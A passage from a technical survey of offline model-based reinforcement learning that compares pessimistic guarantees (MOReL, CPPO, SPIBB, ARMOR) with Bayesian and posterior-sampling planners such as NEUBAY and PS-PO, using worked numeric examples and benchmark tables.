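$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\Big\{J(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\Big\},$$

where $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's path in the model. The factor of 2 is there because the model may already undervalue a policy before the penalty lowers its return again.

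The guarantee is useful only for policies that the model predicts very well. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $\mathcal F$ containing every function bounded by 1, $\lambda$ is 9. The planner then loses at most 0.18 if $u$ is 0.001 at every step of the comparator's path, but the bound rises to 9 out of a possible 10 if $u$ is 0.05.

A smaller class $\mathcal F$ permits a smaller penalty. If values change smoothly with the state, the Wasserstein distance can replace total variation, though Yu and colleagues point out that an engineer usually can't verify such smoothness. In principle, $\mathcal F$ could be as small as the set of true value functions for every policy the planner might consider. A model that is value equivalent on that set for every action would then need no penalty, however badly it predicted the states. The model that confused *x* and *y* doesn't meet this condition,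 because it was exact only for the old value function.

MOReL's theorem assumes a detector that calls a state-action pair "known" only if it can guarantee a total variation error of at most $\alpha$ there. Every other pair leads to HALT, where each step earns the lowest possible reward, $-R_{\max}$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $T$ is the first step at which it takes an unknown pair in the real environment, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

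$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\epsilon+\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the planner's own shortfall. (A further term allows for errors in the distribution of starting states.)

The last term depends on when the best policy leaves known territory, and it is smaller the later that happens. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, returns range from −100 to 100, and the term is 73 if the policy always leaves after 100 steps but 1.3 if it always leaves after 500. The middle term is harder to keep small. It is about 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.0001 but 198 when $\alpha$ is 0.005, so the model has to be extremely accurate in the territory that counts as known.

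Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can avoid paying for missing data. For discount factors of 0.95 and above, they construct problems where the best policy spends a small share $\epsilon_0$ of its footprint on pairs that never appear in the log, and where any policy learned from the log alone loses at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_0}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}\,.$$

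With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_0=0.002$, this is about 1.1. MOReL's corresponding upper bound, with unlimited data, is 40. The two formulas differ only by a constant and the logarithm, but here those produce a wide gap.

### How much data a finite problem needs

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found the best possible rate. Their algorithm is ordinary value iteration on the counted transition frequencies, except that each update subtracts a penalty. The main part of the penalty is proportional to

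$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\hat p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]}{N(s,a)}}\,,$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the log, $\hat p$ is the counted frequency and $V$ is the current value estimate. A smaller part shrinks like $1/N(s,a)$.

This penalty avoids two faults of the practical methods. It depends on the count itself rather than the action's share of the log. It is also decision-aware, because uncertainty about which of two equally valuable states comes next adds nothing to the main part of the penalty. After enough hours with setting *a* of the machine, the penalty almost disappears, even though the setting's results stay random.

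With $S$ states and rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best once the log contains, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{S\,C^\star}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

independent transitions. $C^\star$ is the largest ratio between the best policy's footprint and the data. (Li and colleagues can also use a smaller coefficient that caps the footprint at $1/S$, so a state where the best policy spends nearly all its time need not fill nearly all of the log.) They prove that no algorithm can do better than this rate in the worst case. CPPO's guarantee for finite problems works out at $S^2A\,C^\star/\big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 400 times as much.

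The result establishes how the data requirement grows with the size of the problem, but the constants in its upper and lower bounds are too far apart for an engineer to use it to decide how many hours of data to log. A constant of about 3 million is sufficient in the upper bound, while the constant in the lower bound is about 1/25,000.

The required number of transitions can be much smaller than $S^2A$, the number of entries in the transition table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has 10 million entries, and the log may hold too few transitions to estimate most of them. The algorithm still finds a good policy, in the paper's words, "even when model estimation is completely off". This strongly supports the idea behind decision-aware models, because it shows that a planner can do well with a mostly wrong model as long as the planner accounts for where the errors could affect value.

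Sometimes an engineer can arrange good coverage before knowing the task. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) first explore without seeing rewards, choosing a data-collecting policy that will make later offline learning easy. They then run a pessimistic planner on the data. For tasks of $H$ steps, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for a moderate number of reward functions, if $\varepsilon$ is small. This is essentially the best possible rate even when the learner knows the reward from the start.

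### Doing no worse than the policy in use

An operator with a working system usually cares more about not making it worse than about finding the best policy. The theorems above nearly guarantee this. The log covers the logged policy perfectly, so $C(\pi')=1$ when that policy is the comparator, and the pessimistic planner's policy can fall below it only by a statistical error that shrinks with more data. Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar result for MOReL in finite problems, but the number of trajectories it requires grows with the inverse square of the rarest logged state's share of the data, which is a factor of a million if that share is 0.1%.

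Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, build the comparison into the algorithm, which they call SPIBB. It counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. For any pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ appearances, the new policy has to give the action exactly the probability that the logged policy $\pi_b$ gave it. The planner can redistribute the remaining probability as it likes, using the counted model. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the result satisfies $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_b)-\zeta$, where

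$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal S|}}{\eta}}\;-\;\Big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-\hat J(\pi_b)\Big]$$

and $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of any return. The bracket is the improvement that the model predicts, so a large predicted improvement can outweigh the statistical error.

This rule fixes the problem with simply limiting the planner's distance from the logged policy. If the log contains 100,000 hours of setting *a*, the planner may use that setting all the time under any reasonable threshold, but if it contains only ten hours, the planner has to leave the setting's probability unchanged.

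But the theorem's threshold is far too strict to use. In one test problem, a grid of 25 cells with four actions and $\gamma=0.95$, reducing the statistical term to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 33 million visits to each state-action pair that the planner is free to change, if returns are at most 1. Laroche and colleagues treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune. They also tried a looser rule that lets the planner lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This rule has no safety guarantee, because the rare action might be the good one. Yet it was even safer in their experiments, which generated 100,000 logs for each environment and looked at the worst 1% of results.

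SPIBB requires the logged policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) gives the first guarantees for a learner that must estimate them from the log.

A company may also want to improve on a policy that didn't produce the log. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with a method called ARMOR, which applies the worst case to the difference from a reference policy:

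$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{m\in\mathcal U}\big[J_m(\pi)-J_m(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

Safety follows because the reference policy scores zero in every model, so the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ has a worst-case score of at least zero. If the true model is in the set, then $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This bound has no statistical error term, and the log need not cover the reference policy. The guarantee still holds if the set is too large.

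Ordinary pessimism lacks this property. Suppose the reference policy is worth 5, but the models in the set give it values from 3 to 5, while every model gives another policy a value of 3.5. Ordinary pessimism compares the lowest estimates, 3 and 3.5, and switches to the other policy, losing 1.5. ARMOR keeps the reference policy because switching could lose 1.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the same point with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. The log contains only trips to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. A standard offline method goes left because the log covers only that route. ARMOR also takes into account a model in which going right gives more reward than going left. Under that model, going left would do worse than the reference policy, so ARMOR copies the reference policy.

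Returning the reference policy unchanged would also satisfy the guarantee. A second theorem shows that ARMOR can compete with any policy the log covers, but only if the log also covers the reference policy and the margin that defines $\mathcal U$ is well chosen. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Petrik and colleagues that maximising the worst-case improvement is NP-hard even for simple uncertainty sets, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist.

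### Pessimism over all value-equivalent models

Value-equivalent fitting also defines an uncertainty set, namely all the models that match the same Bellman updates. In the coin-toss example, the fit establishes only that the logged policy succeeds 40% of the time. The success chances $p_a$ and $p_b$ can be anything that averages 0.4, so $p_a$ lies between 0 and 0.8 and $p_b=0.8-p_a$. A policy that chooses *a* with probability $q$ has a return of

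$$10\big[q\,p_a+(1-q)(0.8-p_a)\big].$$

The worst model has $p_a=0$ when $q$ is above one half, which gives a return of $8(1-q)$, and $p_a=0.8$ when $q$ is below one half, which gives $8q$. The guaranteed return is $8\min(q,1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.5$, so the pessimistic planner keeps tossing the coin and is guaranteed 4. The planner that used one model from this set had a predicted return of 7 and an actual return of 2. Always choosing *a* would have returned 6.

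The whole set of value-equivalent models therefore gives a valid but loose bound, while a single model drawn from the set gives none. That model may happen to favour *a*, but nothing in the fit makes this more likely than the opposite.

The looseness comes from the fit, not the data. Suppose the log records 50 outcomes for each action, with success rates of 60% for *a* and 20% for *b*. A fit that conditions on the action can then place $p_a$ between about 0.46 and 0.74 and $p_b$ between about 0.09 and 0.31, each with roughly 95% confidence. The pessimist now chooses *a* with a guarantee of 4.6, and gets 6.

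The result is similar in the example with states *x* and *y*. Both states were worth 5 when the engineer fitted the model, so a value-equivalent model can assign any probability to reaching *x* and still match the old values. Once *x* is worth 9, the models in the set value each action anywhere from 5 to 9. A pessimistic planner is guaranteed at least 5 with either action, but it has no reason to prefer *a*, which is really worth 8.2, over *b*, which is worth 5.4. Refitting to the new values would shrink the set and show that *a* is better, which pessimism alone can't do.

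### Whether the true model has to be in the class

The realizability assumption suits decision-aware models poorly, because their main purpose is to make good use of a model class that can't represent everything. In the machine example, the restricted model could not represent setting *a* correctly, yet the value-aware fit led to the right choice. A weaker assumption, that the class contains a value-equivalent model, would be more convenient.

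Half of the proof would still hold after this change. The lower bound requires only that some model in the set doesn't overrate any policy the planner might choose, so a model that gives each of those policies its true return is enough. Keeping that model in the set is harder. CPPO's likelihood test would reject the value-aware model of the machine, because that model rules out jams under setting *a*, so a single recorded jam gives it a likelihood of zero. The set would have to be based on value errors instead, for every value function the planner might encounter.

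Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, worked out what such a fit requires. Their loss is

$$\mathcal L(w,V,\tilde p)=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[w(s,a)\Big(\mathbb E_{\tilde s\sim\tilde p(\cdot|s,a)}[V(\tilde s)]-V(s')\Big)\Big].$$

This loss is Farahmand's value error with a weight $w$, which compares how often a policy visits a state-action pair with how often the pair appears in the log. Training picks the model with the smallest worst-case loss over a class of weights and a class of value functions. For a given policy, the error in the predicted return is at most $\gamma$ times that worst-case loss. This bound requires the two classes to contain either the policy's true weights and its values in each candidate model, or its weights in each candidate model and its true values. It does not require the model class to contain the true model.

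In the coin-toss example, the weight for the policy that always chooses *a* is 2 on *a* and 0 on *b*. With those weights, the bad model's loss is $10\times(0.1-0.6)=-5$, which equals its error in the value of *a*. If both actions have a weight of 1 instead, the errors cancel and the loss is zero.

For planning, the theorem limits the loss relative to the best policy to twice the bound for a single policy. But it now requires weights for the best policy in every candidate model, and these weights exist only if the log covers all those policies. This brings back the coverage requirement that pessimism removed. Voloshin and colleagues have replaced one strong assumption with another. A designer can check some parts of their assumption before seeing the data, but not the parts that involve the real environment.

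Their experiments show both the benefit and the risk of the new loss. On a cart-pole task, it estimated a policy's return with nearly ten times less error than maximum likelihood, and Farahmand's loss did far worse than either. In a simple linear control problem, using a richer model class produced models that evaluated the given policy better, but planning in those models would have produced a worse policy. They also used the loss to train the models inside MOReL on a pendulum task. With few logged trajectories, this was the only version that outperformed the policy that generated the data.

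Known lower bounds suggest that some extra assumption is unavoidable. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even if every policy's value is linear in known features and the data cover those features well. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that good coverage and a class containing the right value function are not enough in general for efficient learning. Both results concern classes of value functions rather than models, but knowing only that a model class gets the values right provides much the same information, so value equivalence alone probably can't replace realizability. If a class contains the true transition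 model, the learner can test each candidate directly against recorded next states, but it can't test values this way because a log of single transitions doesn't record them.

A guarantee does not necessarily fail when the class is slightly wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss how to relax their assumptions, and Voloshin and colleagues show that imperfect classes of weights and values add an error term to their bound. But Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists offline learning with a wrong model class as an open problem, because nobody has a sharp account of how the error from the class combines with the errors from limited data and poor coverage.

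### What neural ensembles leave out

None of these guarantees carries over to the neural versions of the algorithms. The table shows what is missing in each case.

| Method | What the theorem requires | What the neural version uses |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO and ARMOR | The lowest value over a set that contains the true model | Networks trained to lower the policy's value (an ensemble in RAMBO, a single model in ARMOR's own implementation) |
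| MOPO | A penalty at least as large as the model's error at every state and action | The largest spread that any network predicts |
| MOReL | A guaranteed error of at most $\alpha$ wherever the detector says "known" | Disagreement among four networks, with a tuned threshold |
| SPIBB | Exact counts in a finite problem | Estimated counts, known as pseudo-counts |

Taking the lowest prediction from an ensemble resembles CPPO but covers only a few models from the full set. Suppose two networks both match the coin toss's 40% success rate, one with success chances of 0.1 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, the other with 0.3 and 0.5. A planner that maximises the lower of the two predictions always chooses *b*, with an apparent guarantee of 5, but gets 2. CPPO is protected from this error because the full set also contains models in which *b* never succeeds.

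Training a model against the policy has a related weakness, because gradient training does not ensure that the adversary finds the worst model. If the adversary misses it, the supposed lower bound may be too high, and the planner can then select policies for which it is much too high. By contrast, a planner that misses the best policy loses only the amount by which it fell short, as the $\epsilon$ in MOReL's theorem shows.

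MOPO's condition is stronger than necessary for its proof. The penalty has to exceed the model's error only along the paths of the comparator and of the policy that the planner finally chooses. But the planner chooses that policy partly because its penalty is low, so the search is likely to find places where the penalty is too small. Checking the penalty against a log can't rule out such places, because the penalty can be too small at state-action pairs that the log doesn't contain.

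Adding more networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as they might about the unrecorded wall on the cart's track. Adding one hand-written model with a wall just beyond the last recorded position would do more for the lower bound, because the minimum needs only one model per policy that doesn't overestimate the return. MOReL's HALT state has the same effect wherever the detector correctly flags a state and action as outside the data.

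## Whether pessimism is needed: rollout length and Bayesian planning

Pessimistic methods judge each policy by a low estimate of its value, on the assumption that planners fail offline because they exploit errors in the model. Recent work disputes both this assumption and the need for low estimates. One group gave a standard offline method a perfect model, and on most logs it did far worse than with its learned model. Another group dropped the penalties and planned for the average over plausible models, and its results came close to those of the best pessimistic methods on the usual robot logs.

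### Failure with a perfect model

MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods train a policy on short simulated runs that start from logged states. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the methods' uncertainty penalties fall to zero and they all become the same algorithm. Scores did not rise, as they should have if model error were the only problem.

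The table averages the scores over three D4RL logs for each robot. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | Same procedure, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. This is fair for the walker and for two of the three hopper logs, but too strong for the half-cheetah.

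The explanation lies in where the simulated runs stop. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered from 0, and staying in cell 0 gives a reward of 1 per step. The log covers cells 0 to 3, and each simulated run lasts two steps. A run from cell 3 can reach cell 5, but only as its last state, so the program never simulates an action there. It uses the value of cell 5 to update cell 4 but never updates the value of cell 5. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a run but no policy can reach it sooner.

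With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in cell 0 is worth 10, and cell 5 is worth 5.9, the value of walking back. If the value network's initial guess for cell 5 is 20, the updates give 18 to cell 4, 16.2 to cell 3, and so on down to 11.8 for cell 0. Walking right then seems best from every cell, including cell 0, where the reward is. More two-step runs can't correct the guess. If the corridor ended at cell 8, six-step runs would correct it, because the program would then try actions in every cell.

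A neural network makes this worse, because raising its value for cell 4 tends to raise its value for the similar cell 5, which then raises the value for cell 4 again. On one walker log, the estimated values grew past $10^{10}$, whereas a good policy there is worth about 75 by the same measure.

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics and cut its runs from 30 steps to 10. The policy improved at first, then began heading for states it had never tried, and finally ignored the reward altogether. Supplying correct values at just the edge-of-reach states fixed the problem, although these made up only 0.4% of the states seen in training. This is strong evidence that the explanation holds in the small task.

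The evidence on the robots is less direct. Values of $10^{10}$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but on the three logs that Sims and colleagues checked, the learned models predicted rewards that averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the real ones. So overpredicted rewards can't have caused the values to explode.

RAVL removes the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in each update. Their estimates differ most at states where they have never been updated, so the minimum is low there. This is still pessimism, but about values instead of transitions. With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 across all twelve D4RL robot datasets, and MOBILE averaged 80.0.

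### How much of the failure this explains

A penalty that raises a pessimistic method's benchmark score may therefore be correcting values at the ends of short rollouts, not preventing the planner from exploiting the model. MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks (0.27 to 0.49), probably because both tend to be higher far from the data. Improving the model could then make the policy worse, because the penalty would shrink and correct those values less.

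The theorems about pessimism still hold, because they either assume that the planner finds a nearly optimal policy in the model or add the planner's shortfall to the bound. Training on truncated runs can produce a policy that is far from optimal, even when the training takes place in the true environment.

Model error is also a problem by itself. Tian and colleagues tested image-based planners that use no learned values, and these often did worse with more search. When He and colleagues removed MuZero's value network, its search still failed without the policy prior. Sims and colleagues count MOReL among the affected methods, but its planner can simulate up to 500 steps, so short rollouts probably don't explain why it does worse without the HALT state. They also acknowledge that the models for the main benchmarks are unusually accurate. On tasks with image observations, they kept a penalty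 on model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

Decision-aware models may be more exposed to this fault than ordinary ones. Farahmand's iterative method fits the model to the current value estimates, so inflated values at a few states would also determine which prediction errors model training penalises most. MuZero Unplugged trains its values along logged action sequences, but its search also uses value estimates for what follows actions that aren't in the log. Those estimates could be wrong even if every predicted transition were right.

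### Planning for the average model

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* challenges the use of worst cases. Its method, NEUBAY, uses a posterior, which is a probability distribution over models given the log, and searches for the policy with the highest average return under that distribution. The policy takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards as input, so it can infer during deployment which model matches its environment.

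The paper illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, where each step is a choice between two arms with unknown chances of paying 1. The log holds 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which pays half the time, and none of the second. The predictions of an ensemble fitted to this log differ about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first. With a large enough penalty on this disagreement, the planner always pulls the first arm and earns 0.5 per pull on average, however good the second arm is.

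NEUBAY's agent trains in simulated bandits drawn from the ensemble. The second arm is better in some and worse in others, so the agent learns to try it briefly and then commit to whichever arm seems better. In tests with real second arms, the agent earned slightly less than the pessimist when the second arm was worse and more when it was better.

In an episode of 100 pulls, a simple strategy is to try the second arm ten times and stay with it only if it pays at least six times. The expected total is about 45 if the second arm pays 1% of the time, 47 at 30%, 67 at 70% and 99 at 99%, compared with 50 in every case for the pessimist. If all payoff rates are equally likely, the strategy averages about 60.

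Averaging over models would not help here if the policy had no memory. The second arm's average payoff rate is also 0.5, so a policy that had to fix its choice in advance would have an expected payoff of 50 from either arm.

### Posterior sampling and its guarantee

Uehara and Sun, who proved the guarantee for CPPO, also analysed a planner that has no explicit pessimism. Their algorithm, PS-PO, repeats three steps:

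1. Draw a model at random from the posterior.
2. Compute each action's advantage $A(s,a)$ over the current policy in that model.
3. Multiply the policy's probability for each action by $\exp(\eta A(s,a))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

The sampled models make similar predictions where data are plentiful, so the policy makes steady progress there. Elsewhere their predictions tend to differ, which makes it hard for the planner to keep exploiting the same error.

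A simpler algorithm shows why this can work. It draws one model $m$ from the posterior and follows that model's best policy, $\pi_m$. Let $m^*$ be the true model, and let $\underline J$ be any lower bound on returns that depends only on the log, such as CPPO's worst case. Given the log, $m$ and $m^*$ have the same probability distribution, so $\underline J(\pi_m)$ and $\underline J(\pi_{m^*})$ have the same average. Therefore

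$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_{m^*})-J(\pi_m)\big]=\mathbb E\big[J(\pi_{m^*})-\underline J(\pi_{m^*})\big]+\mathbb E\big[\underline J(\pi_m)-J(\pi_m)\big].$$

The last term is at most zero when the lower bound holds. The remainder is the amount by which the worst case undervalues the best policy, as in CPPO's guarantee. The algorithm never computes $\underline J$, which appears only in the proof. Uehara and Sun call this implicit pessimism.

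For PS-PO with $T$ rounds, $n$ logged transitions and a class $\mathcal M$ of models, they prove that the average loss of the best policy from the rounds is at most

$$\frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{Bayes}}\ln(|\mathcal M|n)}{n}}+\frac{c_2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{T}}\,,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The coefficient $C_{\text{Bayes}}$ measures how well the log covers the best policy of each possible environment, averaged over the prior, the distribution over models before anyone sees the log.

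This guarantee averages over environments drawn from the prior, but an operator has only one environment. In the bandit, the simpler algorithm would draw a payoff rate for the second arm and commit to that arm half the time. If the arm's true payoff rate were 10%, the algorithm would average 0.3 per pull, while the pessimist would get 0.5. Averaged over all payoff rates, both get 0.5. The bound is also uninformative here, because in half of the possible bandits the log contains no data on the best arm.

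The NEUBAY paper proves a related bound for policies with memory. The bound requires the log to cover both the best policy and the Bayesian planner's own policy, on average over the posterior. Pessimism removes the dependence on the planner's own policy, and this bound brings it back in a weaker form.

### Long rollouts in place of a penalty

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to limit overestimated values, and it uses longer rollouts. If a simulated run lasts $H$ steps, the updates along it combine into the target

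$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H\,Q\big(\hat h_{t+H},\pi(\hat h_{t+H})\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $\hat h$ is the history up to that point, and $Q$ is the value network's estimate. Any overestimate at the end of the run has a weight of $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512.

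The drawback is that predicted rewards, which may be wrong, now make up more of the target. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the same dilemma. Short rollouts let biased value updates accumulate over a long task, and long ones let model errors accumulate within the rollout. NEUBAY's error bound measures the distance from the policy's value in the model, not in the real environment, so it can't determine how long a rollout should be. Unlike the argument for long rollouts, the safe horizon favours short horizons when the model is inaccurate.

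NEUBAY makes long rollouts usable in two ways. It normalises the features inside each network, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without normalisation, predicted states in a half-cheetah test diverged after about ten steps. NEUBAY also ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

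Lowering the cutoff shortened the rollouts and made the results much worse. On the twelve D4RL robot logs, the average score was 80.1 with the cutoff at the log's maximum disagreement, 45.1 at the 99th percentile and 22.5 at the 90th. In the failed runs, estimated values were far above the returns the policies earned, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

The cutoff adds no penalty, but it still uses uncertainty to restrain the planner by ending simulated rollouts when the models disagree too much. The paper shows that a planner can do without a penalty, but it doesn't show whether one can do without an uncertainty estimate, because it tests no cutoff above the log's maximum.

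### Where each approach does better

The NEUBAY paper compares its method with published results on 33 logs. The table gives average scores.

| Logs | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 logs) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots (9 logs) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, a simulated hand (6 logs) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6 logs) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

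NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 logs, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 logs of poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 logs of middling behaviour with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 logs of middling behaviour with narrow coverage. On one of those 15, the hopper's medium log, it scored 54.2, while the best pessimistic method scored 110.8.

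Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised that hopper score to 105.8. But a light penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, and a heavy one lowered it to 57.4. On AntMaze, every penalty made the results much worse. So the right amount of pessimism depends on the log. NEUBAY's developers tuned two settings for each log by running policies in the real environment, as did the developers of the methods they compare it with.

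Long rollouts seem to matter more than adaptation for the robots. Without its memory, the agent still averaged 75.8 on the D4RL robots and did slightly better on the NeoRL robots than it did with memory. But on four AntMaze mazes, removing the memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3, perhaps because the agent can't see exactly where the goal is.

Long rollouts can also be combined with pessimism. The NEUBAY paper discusses ADM-v2, a concurrent method that simulates whole episodes and penalises uncertainty. ADM-v2 benefited most from long rollouts when its penalty was strong, which agrees with the settings Lu and colleagues found for the hopper.

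### A guaranteed minimum or a higher average

Average-case planning does well in the bandit partly because a bad pull loses so little reward. Suppose instead that the unseen arm has a 10% chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, the first pull ends the episode with no reward. Otherwise, every pull gives a reward of 1. Trying the arm returns 90 on average over 100 pulls, so the average-case planner pulls it and gets nothing in one deployment in ten. The pessimist keeps to the known arm, and its expected return is 50 whether or not the unseen arm is faulty. Memory can't help the average-case planner, because it discovers the fault only when the episode ends.

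Average-case planning also needs the weights on its models to be about right, whereas a worst-case planner is safe if its set contains the true model, however little weight that model has. Suppose 99 networks predict that the cart on the track will roll freely to the right, and an engineer adds one model with a wall. The worst-case planner now goes left, but the average-case planner still goes right unless the loss from getting stuck is about a hundred times the gain from the larger reward. Deep ensembles only roughly approximate a posterior, and the NEUBAY paper suggests that this may be why the method does worse on narrow logs.

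Pessimism guarantees a minimum return, but that minimum can be low. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts pessimism, which keeps a learner within its data, with the optimism that online learners use to explore. If the logged behaviour is bad and a failed trial does little harm, a learner that stays within the data misses the chance to improve. The NEUBAY paper itself suggests restoring the penalty where failures are dangerous.

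A planner can also optimise a value between the average and the worst case across models. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) draws an ensemble of models, keeps the $k$ that give an action the lowest values, and weights each in proportion to $\exp(-q/\lambda)$, where $q$ is the expected next value under that model. If three models predict 2, 5 and 8 and $\lambda=3$, the weighted value is about 3.3, between the minimum of 2 and the average of 5. A smaller $\lambda$ moves it towards the minimum, and a larger one moves it towards the average.

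This compromise, called PhyB, weakens the guarantee. Even if the true model is always in the ensemble, its theorem allows the estimated return to exceed the true one by up to $\lambda\gamma\ln k/(1-\gamma)$ on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is about 16.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its algorithm, PSPO, as free of pessimism. PSPO draws models from a distribution over the ensemble and applies no uncertainty penalty. Instead, it restrains the policy by penalising departures from a reference policy and limiting the size of each update.

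PSPO's weighting of the models is also risky, because it favours models whose predictions agree with the current value network and doesn't compare them with recorded outcomes. Suppose the network wrongly values an action at 9, and two models imply values of 9 and 1. The squared disagreements are 0 and 64, so with a weight of 0.1 on disagreement the first model gets 99.8% of the probability. An overestimated value can therefore raise the probability of the model that supports it, and the limits on the policy are then the main protection.
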